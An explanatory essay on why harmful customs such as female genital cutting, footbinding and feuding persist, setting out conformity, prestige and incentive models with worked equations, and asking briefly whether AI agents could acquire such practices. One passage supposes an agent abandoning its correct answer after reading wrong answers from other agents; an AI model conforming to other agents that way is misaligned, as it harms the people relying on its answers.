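# Harmful Cultural Practices: Why They Persist, and Whether AI Agents Could Acquire Them

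## What makes a cultural practice harmful, and why its survival is a puzzle

A harmful cultural practice is a custom that people learn from one another and that injures or impoverishes those who follow it, or leaves them with fewer children. Female genital cutting, in which someone removes or injures part of a girl's external genitals for no medical reason, is among the best documented. It can cause severe bleeding, infection, trouble urinating and death, and it has no health benefit. More than 200 million women and girls had undergone it by 2017, according to *Study: A New Strategy To Stop Female Genital Mutilation*, from the New York radio station WNYC.

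People who live with a harmful custom can see much of what it does, compare it with what their neighbours do, and stop. For example, the priests and nobles of Hawaii abolished their own food taboos, and a Pawnee chief in North America tried to end human sacrifice. It is therefore puzzling that many harmful customs last longer than a generation or two. A similar puzzle now arises for AI agents, which are programs that read and sometimes imitate each other's output, and that learned most of what they know from human writing.

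### Three measures of harm, and who bears it

Whether a custom counts as harmful depends on what one measures. Biologists measure fitness, meaning reproductive success, usually counted in surviving children or later descendants. A maladaptive trait lowers the fitness of its carrier (the person who follows the practice and bears its harm) compared with an available alternative. Barrett and Armstrong (2023), in *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand*, point out that evolutionary theorists judge an act against the options available in the local setting. A man who refuses to avenge his dead may lose more than he saves if every other family takes revenge. Revenge is then adaptive for him, even if the whole district would be better off without feuds.

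Wellbeing includes health, pain, fear, and how people judge their own lives. It can differ from fitness, and cutting may be a case where the two diverge. The Kuwait Times reported in 2017 that, across 47 West African ethnic groups, the children of cut women survived more often where cutting was the norm and less often where it was rare. Howard and Gibson (2017), who ran the analysis in *Fitness consequences of a socially learned behaviour*, acknowledged that a net benefit from a physical injury is hard to accept. Macfarlane (2017), in *Claims female genital mutilation can have evolutionary benefits are unproven*, replied that the evidence was very limited. This dispute is only about the effect on fitness, since the injury is not in doubt.

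A practice can also help or hurt the group. Suppose a village expects every man to stand guard one night a week. Each guard loses sleep, and a man who skips his turn is still protected by the others, but villages with guards are more likely to survive raids. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviews the theory that competition between groups spreads customs that benefit them. Smith doubts parts of the theory and notes that a person's own fitness often rises and falls with the group's, so apparent sacrifice can be self-interest. Barrett and Armstrong add that cultural evolution benefits groups only in rather special circumstances. We therefore can't assume that a custom helps the group just because it burdens individuals.

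None of these measures shows who decides. Most girls at risk of cutting are under 15, and relatives usually make the choice for them. Relatives who bear little of the harm themselves have little reason to stop, even when the harm is obvious. Their relationship to the girl may also matter. *Indirect questioning method reveals hidden support for female genital cutting*, a study from Ethiopia, starts from the prediction that people will more readily support cutting a daughter-in-law than a daughter, because injury to a blood relative should worry them more.

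The table compares five practices on these measures. The cattle-killing, witchcraft and feuding examples come from the anthropologist Robert Edgerton's 2000 essay *Traditional Beliefs and Practices*.

| Practice | Who chooses, who bears | Carrier's fitness | Carrier's wellbeing | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female genital cutting | Relatives choose, girls bear | Disputed; may depend on the local norm | Clear harm | No established benefit |
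| Xhosa cattle-killing, southern Africa, 1856–57 | Prophets urged it, households starved | Severe loss | Severe harm | Destroyed the kingdom |
| Navajo belief in witches | The community believes, the accused suffer | No good measurements | Fear and violence | Disputed; perhaps some cohesion |
| Feuding | Kin groups choose, members and bystanders bear | Can pay locally, if others feud too | Harm | Some groups destroyed themselves |
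| Small families | Couples choose and bear | Fewer children; later descendants need checking | Often a gain | Depends on the measure |

The row on small families is awkward because few people who have them would call them harmful, yet they look worse than cutting if harm is measured only by the number of children people have.

### The assumption that lasting customs are useful

For much of the twentieth century, many anthropologists would have denied that the survival of harmful customs was a puzzle. They reasoned that just as natural selection had produced feathers and camouflage, some similar process must have weeded out customs that failed to meet people's needs, so a custom that had lasted must be useful. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1975 that even a bizarre practice would make "adaptive sense" once one understood it. Clyde Kluckhohn and Dorothea Leighton applied the same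 reasoning to the Navajo belief in witches. They acknowledged that the belief caused fear and violence and made innocent people suffer, but concluded that it held the society together by letting the Navajo direct at witches the anger they felt toward friends and relatives.

When a society's customs plainly served nobody, scholars tended to fall back on blaming colonial officials, missionaries or traders, who had nearly always arrived before the anthropologists. With both explanations available, it is hard to think of an observation that could have counted against the assumption.

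Edgerton attacked it in *Sick Societies* (1992) and in the later essay. He went through a number of ethnographic books, picked more or less at random, and found only a handful that examined the bad consequences of any custom. The record looked favourable partly because few people had looked for harm. He also asked why the Navajo needed witches to keep the peace when other societies had solved the same problems with less suffering.

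Edgerton's own account starts with how badly people judge risk. The Lele of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) lived among many deadly diseases but worried about bronchitis, infertility and lightning. They largely ignored tuberculosis, which was far more common than lightning strikes. Some problems, such as soil erosion, develop too slowly for anyone to notice in time. Others are obvious, but solving them would require somebody to give up a privilege, and Edgerton asks whether men will do so to benefit women. Most of the time people do not weigh their customs, and keep them as long as they work just well enough. He concludes that a traditional practice may be anything from useful to deadly.

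Edgerton's examples show that harmful customs exist, but not their frequency, because he chose the examples for being harmful. He says that nobody knows how common such customs are.

The more serious objection is that evidence can show how cultures score on a chosen measure, but not which measure to choose. *Cultural Relativism 2.0* (Brown, 2008) traces this objection to the students of Franz Boas, the founder of American academic anthropology, who held that an outsider should interpret a culture by its own logic and not rank it on a universal scale. The anthropologist Richard Shweder makes a similar argument in the same volume as Edgerton's essay, without naming Edgerton. Shweder writes that the United States is more advanced than India if the measure is survival in the first nine months after birth, but that India comes out ahead if counting starts at conception, so that abortions lower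 the survival rate.

Brown reports that Edgerton answered by calling for research on the needs and predispositions all humans share, which could help separate harmful customs from beneficial ones. He also declined to rank whole societies. His stronger reply is probably his record of tribal people's own ambivalence and even disgust about their customs. Kirkus Reviews credited him with this in its 1992 review of *Sick Societies*, though it faulted the second half of the book for circular reasoning. When people object to their own customs, the standard is no longer an outsider's, but the charge that he imposes an outside standard has more force where they approve.

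Another problem is that two of the three definitions of maladaptation in his book, quoted in the blog essay *A critique of cultural relativism*, apply to whole societies. One requires that a population or its culture fail to survive because of its beliefs or institutions, and the other requires that its members be dissatisfied enough to threaten the society's viability. A custom could injure every girl for a thousand years and meet neither definition if the society otherwise ran smoothly. It therefore helps to distinguish the carrier's fitness, the carrier's wellbeing and the group's fortunes.

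### How people copy, and why copying pays

A cultural trait is any belief, skill or practice that a person acquires from others. Social learning means acquiring such traits by watching or listening to other people instead of by trial and error. For example, a child may learn to tie shoelaces from a sister.

Unbiased copying means adopting an option with a probability equal to its share among the people observed. If six of ten neighbours heat with wood, a newcomer who imitates one of them at random has a 60 percent chance of heating with wood. A newcomer with a conformist bias would choose wood more often than that, say 80 percent of the time, because most people do. This excess defines the bias, since an unbiased copier can also end up with the majority. Santoro, Nascimento and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution*, give the example of a villager who cannot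 judge building designs and so builds the common kind of house, reasoning that many of them are still standing.

Prestige bias is a preference for copying people whom others respect, including in matters that have nothing to do with why they are respected. Villagers may take a skilled fisherman's advice on growing crops. Success bias is a preference for copying whoever seems to do best. A gardener who imitates the neighbour with the biggest tomatoes may copy the useless habit of planting by the moon as well as the good compost. Content bias depends on the idea itself. A story about a rat in a restaurant kitchen spreads further than a story about a clean kitchen because it disgusts people.

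Each of these rules lets a person adopt a trait without knowing whether it works. *Sex ratios and gender norms* (2024) applies this to social norms, which can spread because they are popular or because high-status people follow them, regardless of their payoff.

People learn this way mostly because finding things out for themselves can be so risky. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that social learning, more than raw brainpower, let humans spread over a wider range than any other land animal. Santoro and colleagues describe pregnant women who avoid certain fish that can cause miscarriage. The women don't know why they avoid these fish; they copy relatives and local experts. A woman who tested the fish herself would risk her pregnancy.

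Copying every custom can be the best rule even though it lets in bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a young farmer inherits twenty customs. Eighteen bring 2 units of benefit each, two do 4 units of harm each, and finding out whether a custom is harmful takes 3 units of effort. Copying everything brings 36 minus 8, or 28. Testing everything and keeping only the good customs brings 36 minus 60, a loss of 24. Rejecting everything brings nothing. The farmer therefore does best by copying everything, and the two harmful customs pass to the next generation. Copying a single custom is worthwhile until the farmer thinks it more than one-third likely to be harmful, and a custom picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Above one-third, the farmer should reject the custom untested, because a test takes 3 units of effort and can gain at most 2.

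On this view, maladaptation is a by-product of low-effort learning. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) argue in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* that people often cannot see what a custom is for, so they have to take it on trust to get the benefit, and this trust leaves them open to false beliefs and exploitation. They expect people to trust warnings most, since ignoring a real danger usually does more harm than heeding an imaginary one. A custom that was good when people adopted it can also become harmful when conditions change, and Barrett and Armstrong cite work suggesting that conformist learning can keep a group following its old customs until the group goes extinct.

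Smith doubts that people are this passive. He reads the evidence as showing that people evaluate norms and, where they can, reshape them to their own advantage. A learner who did that would surely do better than one who copied blindly. The by-product account is compatible with some of this. It works best where the harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace, as with kuru, a fatal brain disease that people in Papua New Guinea caught at funeral feasts and that could take decades to appear. Santoro and colleagues mention that communities tend to have fewer plant remedies for serious diseases than for mild ones, perhaps because people soon notice that a remedy is useless when the patient dies. That would fit the account, but they also acknowledge that there may simply be fewer plants that work against serious diseases.

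Ignorance of the harm is a poor explanation for female genital cutting, because the pain and bleeding are immediate and visible to everyone present. Families may not know about some of the later complications, but something else must keep the practice going. Possible explanations include the marriage prospects of uncut girls, which depend on what other families do, and the use of a harmful act as a signal.

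### What a study has to show

To establish that a harmful practice persists through culture, a study needs evidence on four points.

Showing that a practice causes harm requires comparing people who follow it with similar people who don't, in the same place and at the same time. If poor families are more likely to follow a custom and also lose more children, poverty may explain the deaths. A study should also say whether it measured fitness or wellbeing, because a result on one does not carry over to the other.

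A practice is cultural only if people acquire it from each other. Similar behaviour alone doesn't show this, because neighbours may have the same soil or landlord, and relatives may behave alike partly because they share genes. Better evidence comes from tracing who learned from whom, or from migrants who take up the habits of their new home.

The practice has to last, ideally across generations and despite chances to drop it. The Xhosa cattle-killing doesn't meet this criterion. Prophets spread it by persuasion and it was catastrophic, but it ended in little more than a year. Although it shows how much damage a belief can do, it does very little to explain why harmful customs endure.

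Finally, the proposed mechanism has to explain the facts better than its rivals do. Most cases are weakest here, because several mechanisms predict that a common practice will stay common. Their predictions differ only when something changes. If people keep a custom because they don't know the harm it does, good information should end it. If they keep it because each family needs the others to move first, information alone will do little, but a joint public promise might do a lot. If someone else benefits from the custom and can punish those who quit, both approaches may fail until that person loses power. Researchers also have to seriously consider the old possibility that the custom is useful after all.

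### What harm means for an AI agent

A language model is a program that continues a text, a small piece at a time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts human writing well, then adjust them further, often using people's ratings of its answers. Those numbers usually stay fixed once the model is in use, so anything new has to come from its context, the text it can see when it produces its next output. An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, reading and writing as it goes. It can acquire a trait through training, in which case the trait tends to stay, or from context, in which case the trait lasts as long as the text does, though the agent can pass it on by writing it into a shared file. Harm to an agent can't be measured by how many children it has, and whether it has any wellbeing is an open question, but harm to a carrier can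 still be measured in two ways. The agent may do worse on its task than it would have without the copied trait, or it may act against its own trained preference, meaning the choice it makes when it sees no other agent's example. If an agent picks the right answer nine times in ten alone, but picks the wrong one after reading wrong answers from ten other agents, it is harmed in the first way, and anyone who relied on its answer is harmed too.

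## Models of copying: how imitation keeps harmful practices common

If people keep a harmful custom because they copy each other, the copying must be strong enough to outweigh the harm. Researchers use simple mathematical models to work out how strong that is. They imagine a population in which each person either follows a practice or doesn't, give everyone a rule for copying, and track the share of followers from one generation to the next.

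### Copying the majority

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson worked out the standard rule for conformist copying in 1985. *Model 5*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on modelling cultural change, explains it step by step. A young person looks at three adults picked at random, and adopts the practice if all three follow it but not if none do. If two follow it, an unbiased copier adopts it with probability 2/3 and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one follows it, those probabilities are 1/3 and 1/3 − D/3. D is the strength of the conformist bias, from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the young person always sides with the majority).

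Let p be the share of the population that follows the practice now. The chance that all three adults follow it is p³, the chance that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that exactly one does is 3p(1 − p)². Multiplying each of these by the matching probability of adoption, and adding up, gives the share in the next generation, p′:

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Unbiased copying would leave the share at p, so the term after the plus sign is the effect of conformity. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the population is evenly split and falls to zero when everyone behaves alike, since learners then have only one behaviour to copy. The factor 2p − 1 is the share who follow the practice minus the share who don't. It is 0.2 when 60 percent follow the practice and −0.2 when 40 percent do, so a majority practice becomes more common and a minority practice becomes rarer. With D = 0.3, a practice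 at 60 percent rises to 61.4 percent in one generation. The share stays constant only at 0, 50 or 100 percent, and at 50 percent any small chance change will start it moving towards 0 or 100.

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a different formula and finds that even weak conformity eventually leads everyone to adopt whichever trait was most common at the start. This is true when nothing else favours either option, but a harmful practice may be at a disadvantage.

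Call the handicap s. Suppose that followers are less likely than other people to pass their behaviour on, by a fraction s, because some of them die young or because onlookers notice the harm. Without conformity, the practice would shrink by about s p(1 − p) each generation. When D and s are both small, the two effects roughly add together, and the change per generation is

p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) − s]

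The practice grows when the bracket is positive and declines when it is negative. The bracket is zero when D(2p − 1) = s, which gives a threshold of

p = 1/2 + s/(2D)

With D = 0.3 and s = 0.1, the threshold is about 67 percent. A practice at 60 percent loses about one percentage point in the next generation, while one at 75 percent gains about one. A practice can therefore harm its followers in every generation and still spread to everyone, as long as more than two-thirds of people already follow it. The same would hold for AI agents if they followed majorities disproportionately. But if the practice's handicap, s, is larger than the strength of conformity, D, the threshold is above 100 percent and the practice declines from any starting point.

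The handicap, s, measures only harm that makes a practice less likely to be copied. If a practice causes years of pain, but its followers live as long as anyone else and nobody thinks less of the practice, s is zero.

Conformity can't make a rare practice common. With the same numbers, a harmful practice at 5 percent falls to about 3 percent in a generation, because conformity and the handicap now both work against it. Something else has to get it past the threshold. The practice may have been useful before conditions changed, or respected people may have taken it up. In small groups, it could also pass the threshold by luck. Suppose 40 percent of the people in a region follow the practice, and ten people picked at random from the region leave to found a village. About one time in eighteen, at least seven of the ten will be followers, which puts the village above the threshold. With a hundred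 founders, this would practically never happen.

A minority practice can also spread when there are several alternatives to it. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* examines traits with many equally good variants. When learners observe three people, conformity favours whichever variant is most common at the start, so a practice that 40 percent of people follow can displace four alternatives that 15 percent each follow.

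The same arithmetic applies to giving up a custom, which is also an innovation. In the example, the alternative has to reach 33 percent before it can grow without further help. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, derived a similar takeoff point for new practices that have some appeal but that conformity holds back. The point always lies below 50 percent, and people who promote innovations often put it at 20 to 30 percent. In two Iowa farming communities, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20 percent of farmers and only six more to reach 99 percent. Henrich also found that if conformity has more than half the weight in people's choices, no rare practice spreads, however attractive it is.

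### Why selection would favour conformity

The bias towards copying the majority protects harmful customs, but Henrich and Boyd (1998) argue in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* that natural selection would still favour it because it usually helps the learner. Suppose 70 percent of the adults in a district do the right thing, and the rest are newcomers or have drawn the wrong lesson from experience. A child who copies one adult at random will be right 70 percent of the time, but a child who copies the majority of three random adults will be right 78 percent of the time. Following the majority filters out mistakes as long as people's own experience keeps good behaviour more common than bad.

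The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that a strong conformist bias would preserve outdated behaviour after an environment changes, because that behaviour would still be the most common. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations to test this. They divided a population into groups whose environment could switch between two states, each favouring a different behaviour. The simulated people inherited how much they relied on others instead of their own experience, and how strongly they conformed when they copied. At the start, almost all of them learned entirely for themselves. People with the wrong behaviour for the current environment died more often, so the tendencies of better learners spread.

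In the simulations, conformity evolved whenever people came to rely heavily on copying, provided there was at least a little migration between groups. When the environment stayed the same in 98 percent of generations, people copied about two-thirds of the time. When it stayed the same in only 70 percent, they copied about a fifth of the time, but still conformed strongly when they did. Tooby was right that change makes copying riskier, but the populations adapted mainly by copying less, so enough people learned for themselves to make the new behaviour common.

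People also copied more when they could learn less from experience. Henrich and Boyd note that people learn not to touch the radiator cap on an overheated engine after one painful mistake. It is much harder to learn from experience that sunbathing causes skin cancer 20 or 30 years later. In the simulations where experience was a poor guide, about 85 percent of learning was social. This suggests that people copy most when harm is slow and hard to trace, as it was with kuru.

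Conformity may also explain why neighbouring groups keep different customs. If 5 percent of each group took their ideas about a fair bride price from the other group every generation, unbiased copying would soon erase the difference. Yet the Nuer of southern Sudan spent more than a century on land they had conquered from the Dinka without becoming Dinka, though both peoples herded cattle with the same technology. People on the coast of New Guinea had probably seen feathered arrows for centuries but didn't feather their own, even though feathered arrows are better for hunting. Henrich and Boyd accept that punishing people who break with custom could also keep groups different, and these examples don't show whether conformity or punishment was responsible.

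The advantage of conformity depends on some people continuing to learn for themselves. *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse* (Whitehead and Richerson, 2009) presents a model in which such people can disappear. The environment in the model varies as "red noise", meaning that most of the variation comes in large but rare swings, as when a climate stays mild for centuries and then turns dry. During the calm, people who work things out for themselves spend effort learning what they could have copied, so copiers can replace them. After that, nobody's behaviour tracks the environment. When the swing comes, people go on imitating each other's outdated behaviour, and the population may collapse or die out. Whitehead told Newswise that when everyone learns from each other, "they lose track of what's going on in their surroundings."

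The way the environment changes probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier simulations. In those simulations, the environment had the same chance of flipping in every generation, so learning for oneself never stayed useless for long. Whitehead and Richerson found that populations were less likely to lose their individual learners when learning alone put the learner at little disadvantage, when the population was large, or when people learned from their parents instead of the population at large. Once the individual learners were gone, the population was likely to die out unless people preferred to copy those who were doing well.

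*Conformists may kill civilizations* (Jones, 2009) mentions the Maya of southern Mexico and the Norse settlers of Greenland as populations that too much copying may have helped to destroy. Over-hunting, deforestation and overpopulation are more familiar explanations for such collapses, and the collapses' broad resemblance to the model can't rule them out. The model also doesn't fit long-lasting harmful customs well, because a custom that kills off its followers disappears with them. It better explains how a group can keep following a ruinous practice when it most needs to change.

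People may not conform as rigidly as this. In *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, Hong modelled learners who weigh both how common a practice is and how well it seems to work. Moderate conformity worked best because it kept inferior practices from spreading but still let better ones take over. If people learn like this, a common practice with an obviously better alternative should be hard to sustain by conformity alone.

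### Copying the respected

Unlike conformity, prestige can make a rare practice common. It is often hard to tell who is good at something. A mother who wants to keep her children healthy, for example, can't easily tell which of her neighbours are skilled and which have been lucky. Respect is a useful clue, because people tend to earn it through skill and it reflects the judgement of everyone who has dealt with the person. But it doesn't show which of the person's habits made them successful. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, note that people also infer prestige from job titles, clothing and a confident manner. These are easier to observe than success but less reliable.

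Suppose respected people follow the harmful practice and their prestige gives it a boost b. The bracket in the earlier equation becomes D(2p − 1) − s + b. With D = 0.3 and s = 0.1, a boost of 0.2 lowers the threshold from 67 percent to 33 percent, and a boost above 0.4 lets the practice grow from almost nothing. If the respected people later lose interest, the threshold returns to 67 percent, but by then nearly everyone may follow the practice, and conformity can keep it going. Someone studying the custom generations later might find no trace of what started it. Holding b constant overstates the effect of prestige, though, because the practice no longer sets respected people apart once ordinary people have taken it up.

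Nakata and colleagues describe a model by Ihara in which people seek prestige even though it leads them to have fewer children. The behaviour still spreads if those who engage in it tend to have higher status, because others copy them. Boyd and Richerson described a runaway process in which prestige becomes attached to extreme traits and leads a culture toward harmful ones. Nakata and colleagues point out that such models assume from the start that prestige is out of line with what is good for people, so they don't explain how this mismatch arose.

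Learners can also judge prestige by watching whom other people copy. Nakata and colleagues simulated a hundred agents, each with one of two equally good traits. In one version, ten agents permanently had ten times as much prestige as the rest. In the other, all agents started with equal prestige, and an agent's prestige was the number of times others had copied it. Every agent also had a small chance of switching traits at random.

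When agents gained prestige by being copied, each act of copying made the copied agent more likely to be copied again, until nearly everyone copied a single agent. When random switching between traits was rare, this made little difference, and one trait took over whether prestige was fixed or gained by being copied. When random switching was more frequent, neither trait stayed dominant under fixed prestige. If prestige came from being copied, one trait did become dominant, but the other often replaced it abruptly. When the bias was strong, 80 percent or more of the population sometimes changed trait in a single step.

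Attention alone can therefore make an arbitrary practice nearly universal. The simulation doesn't show how harmful a practice could be and still spread this way, because neither trait was harmful. The sudden reversals also look more like fashion than like a custom that lasts for centuries, and Nakata and colleagues compare them to trends on social media. Explaining an old custom this way would require another mechanism that keeps it common after the celebrities have moved on.

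### Copying apparent success

Copying whoever gets the best results, rather than whoever is popular or respected, can protect a population if learners can tell who is really doing better. In Whitehead and Richerson's model, where the people being copied really were doing better, this strategy kept populations from dying out. Outside a model, learners have to go by appearances. A farmer who clears every tree from a hillside may have the best harvest in the valley for several years before the soil washes away.

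In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists to study what happens when appearances mislead. The scientists ran experiments on an artificial world, and each scientist's theory was a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. The scientists could judge a theory only by how well it fitted the data they had collected, which Louis and Dubova call its perceived performance. Louis and Dubova could also measure its actual performance by testing it against the artificial world itself. Scientists whose theories looked poor tended to copy parts of theories that looked better, and the strength of this preference varied between simulations.

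Over 2,301 simulations, theories generally looked better than they were, even when the scientists didn't learn from each other, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. When scientists had a stronger preference for apparent success, perceived performance tended to be slightly better and average actual performance very slightly worse (a correlation of −0.05). The average changed little because the worst theories improved (0.36) while the best got worse (−0.57), and these effects mostly cancelled out. By copying whatever looked good, the scientists got rid of bad theories quickly, but they also converged on a few similar ideas and missed better ones.

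The loss was clearer when Louis and Dubova had a computer search for the settings that made theories look as good as possible. The search produced a strong preference for copying apparent success, combined with the most flexible theories. Communities with these settings outscored about 81 percent of randomly configured ones on perceived performance, but only about 32 percent on actual performance. A flexible theory can fit chance patterns in the data, and other scientists then copy it because it fits so well. The search changed the flexibility of the theories as well as the copying, so the poor result can't be attributed to copying alone.

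Copying the successful should therefore protect learners fairly well from customs that do obvious harm, such as a planting method that ruins the crop in its first year. It protects them much less when the harm comes late or falls on someone they aren't watching. Louis and Dubova warn that their results may not apply to real science. Every scientist in a simulated community used the same copying strategy and held only one theory at a time, whereas real communities are more varied, and a few stubborn people might preserve better ideas.

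### Remedies that spread because they fail

A practice may also spread because people see more of it. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, used this idea to explain why useless medical treatments are so common. In their model, a sick person tries a new treatment, and other sick people who see it adopt it at a steady rate, without knowing whether it works. In the simplest version, each patient keeps displaying the treatment until they recover, give up on it or die. Patients who recover slowly are more likely to give up.

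A treatment can spread if each patient wins more than one convert on average. This average is the rate at which a patient wins converts, divided by the combined rate of recovering, giving up the treatment and dying. In the table's example, as in the paper's standard case, a patient seen using the treatment wins one convert a month, and the illness lasts two months on average if untreated. This is a recovery rate of 0.5 a month. The other numbers are invented, and the example leaves out deaths.

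| Treatment | Recovery rate per month | Rate of giving up per month | Converts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Useless | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| Harmful | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.18 |

The effective treatment dies out because its patients get better and stop displaying it. The useless one spreads even though its users are three times as likely to give up, and even the harmful one, which doubles the length of the illness, gains more converts than the effective one. These results depend on how soon users give up. If users of the useless treatment gave up at a rate of 0.8 a month, each would convert only 0.77 others on average, and it would die out too.

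Tanaka and colleagues found that bad treatments do best when people stick with them, when the illness usually passes by itself, and when patients stop displaying a treatment once they are well. People may stick with a treatment because it is customary or because it took effort to learn. Effective treatments do better when an illness keeps coming back, since their users survive to display them again, and when people keep using them in good health. Useless ways of finding food may be rare for similar reasons, since hunger returns every day and people soon drop a method that doesn't feed them.

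Tanaka and colleagues' examples of useless treatments include a drink made from rotting snakes for leprosy and burning the legs of lame horses. Horse owners have used burning for thousands of years, and still do in many countries, although trials have found that it doesn't work. The owner, who decides whether to give up on the treatment, doesn't feel the pain it causes the horse.

Tanaka and colleagues also argue against several rival explanations. One is that some ideas spread well regardless of how they affect the people who hold them. They reply that in medicine this would mean, implausibly, that people prefer treatments that fail. They reject conformity because it would preserve a bad treatment only if the treatment had once worked or had helped the group, and there is no evidence that healing crystals ever did either. Sexual attraction can spread harmful traits, but people don't usually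 take medicine to look attractive. Copying prestigious people should work against alternative treatments in Western countries, where doctors have high prestige and have mostly opposed such treatments.

The argument against conformity is weaker than it looks, because a treatment only has to be common already, for whatever reason, for conformity to preserve it. Longer display can spread a treatment from a single inventor, so it could make the treatment common, and conformity could then help keep it common. Tanaka and colleagues concede that prestige is a more credible explanation in small pre-industrial societies, where the healer may be among the most respected people.

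Their own explanation holds only if patients can't tell which treatments work before trying them. If they could, only effective treatments would spread. People do ask each other what helped, but the answers are unreliable when most patients would have recovered anyway. The mechanism also requires that patients stop displaying a treatment once it succeeds. It could apply to a repeated treatment such as bloodletting, but hardly to female genital cutting, which a girl usually undergoes once and which doesn't treat an illness that could end.

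### From a possible mechanism to a real case

These models refute the old assumption that a lasting custom must be useful. In the conformist equation, a practice with a handicap and no benefit can last indefinitely. The models also show what researchers would have to measure, such as how strongly people over-follow the majority and how long they persist with a remedy that isn't working. They can't show that any actual custom survives this way, because the examples use invented values of D and s rather than values estimated from a real village.

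Henrich tried to connect the models to real cases by looking at how adoption changes over time. If people adopted new practices only through their own trials, adoption would be fastest at the start, when the most people have yet to switch, and would then slow down. Biased copying produces an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a slow finish. Most of the curves from more than 3,000 studies of innovations are S-shaped, and Henrich concluded that biased copying is the main force in the spread of new behaviour. But the equation he used for copying also describes epidemics. Farmers who first heard of hybrid corn from a neighbour and then judged it on its merits could produce an S-shaped curve too. The shape is good evidence that a practice spread through contact between people, but it doesn't show which bias they had, if any.

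When nearly everyone already follows a custom, the curve is flat whatever the mechanism, so a better test would be to persuade some people to stop and see what the others do. With the numbers used earlier, conformity would restore a harmful custom if a fifth of a unanimous village gave it up, but if two-fifths did, the custom would keep declining without further persuasion. Even this result would not prove that people were conforming, because families could behave the same way without imitating anyone if each had good reason to wait for the others to stop first.

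## Models of incentives: when giving up a harmful practice costs more than keeping it

People can know that a practice is harmful, wish it would end, and still follow it because stopping alone would leave them worse off. They may need partners who follow the same practice, or fear their neighbours' punishment. The practice may be the only proof of character that others accept. Or the people who benefit from it may be able to keep it going even though it harms everyone else.

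### Practices that work only if others follow them

In imperial China, when girls were about six to eight, their families bent their toes under the foot and bandaged their feet tightly to mould them to a length of about four inches. Footbinding lasted for roughly a thousand years but mostly ended within one generation. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) tried to explain why it lasted so long and ended so suddenly. He applied the same explanation to infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, which leaves only a small opening for urine and menstrual blood.

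Mackie argues that both are coordination norms, practices worth following only because enough others follow them. The usual example is which side of the road to drive on. Pakistanis drive on the left, and when a local religious party decreed that the pious must drive on the right, it withdrew the decree within two weeks because of serious accidents. Sweden managed to change sides in 1967 by having every driver switch at the same hour.

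With footbinding and infibulation, families had to coordinate marriage. Once parents believed that no man would marry a woman with natural feet, and men believed that such a woman would be unfaithful, each family had a good reason to bind its daughters' feet, even if it hated doing so. Mackie assumes that people badly want to marry and raise children of their own, so hardly anyone would risk a daughter's marriage to protest the practice.

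Mackie traces both customs to rulers with so many wives and concubines that they used drastic methods to keep them faithful. Families of the next rank competed to place their daughters in the palace, so they copied and exaggerated the custom. As their daughters married upwards, the men of that rank looked for wives lower down, and the competition spread to poorer families. He compares this to a theatre in which the tallest people take the front row and then stand up, so everyone behind them has to stand too. The audience is still standing long after the tall people have left, because anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. His evidence for how the customs began is thin, and he calls the origins of genital cutting obscure, but his account of why the customs lasted doesn't depend on their origins.

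Mackie accepts that some people didn't understand the harm. Some Sudanese women told an interviewer that they urinated normally, but when she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. They had no uncut women to compare themselves with. Mackie also describes "belief traps", beliefs that people dare not test. For example, the Bambara of Mali believed that a man would die if his penis touched a clitoris during sex.

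A 1980 survey of Somali university students suggests that many people did see the harm. Of the 70 women, 60 percent thought people should abandon cutting, but 66 percent planned to have their own daughters cut, so at least 26 percent opposed the practice and still intended to continue it. Mackie calls this a sure sign of a bad convention, which is too strong because a woman who feared her relatives' anger might have given the same answers.

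Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, model the argument as a simple game. Some families cut their daughters and want cut wives for their sons, while the others do neither. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. A successful marriage brings a family a benefit b. Cutting harms a family by an amount c, which includes the girl's pain and the risk to her life and is smaller than b.

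If a share x of families cut, a cutting family has a chance x of meeting another like it, so it earns bx − c on average. A family that doesn't cut earns b(1 − x). The two are equal when

x = (b + c)/(2b)

With b = 10 and c = 4, this is 70 percent.

| Share of families that cut | A cutting family earns | A non-cutting family earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 |
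| 0% | −4 | 10 |

Every family would be better off if nobody cut, with a payoff of 10 instead of 6. But a family that stops alone falls from 6 to 0. If more than 70 percent of families cut, cutting has the higher payoff and spreads to everyone, while below that share it dies out. In a village where everyone cuts, more than 30 percent of families therefore have to stop together for the practice to disappear.

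The threshold can also be written as 1/2 + c/(2b), the same form as the threshold for conformist copying, 1/2 + s/(2D). A village of conformists could therefore tip at the same point as a village of calculating parents. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing what people expect others to do. Parents who are only waiting for others should give up the practice once they are sure that the others will, whereas conformists respond to what they have seen people do.

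The game treats the girl's pain as a cost to the family that decides. Mackie would agree, since he says in UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10* that parents cut their daughters out of love and "will stop because they love them." If parents counted only a quarter of the cost, c would be 1 and the threshold would fall to 55 percent, so more than 45 percent of families would have to stop together.

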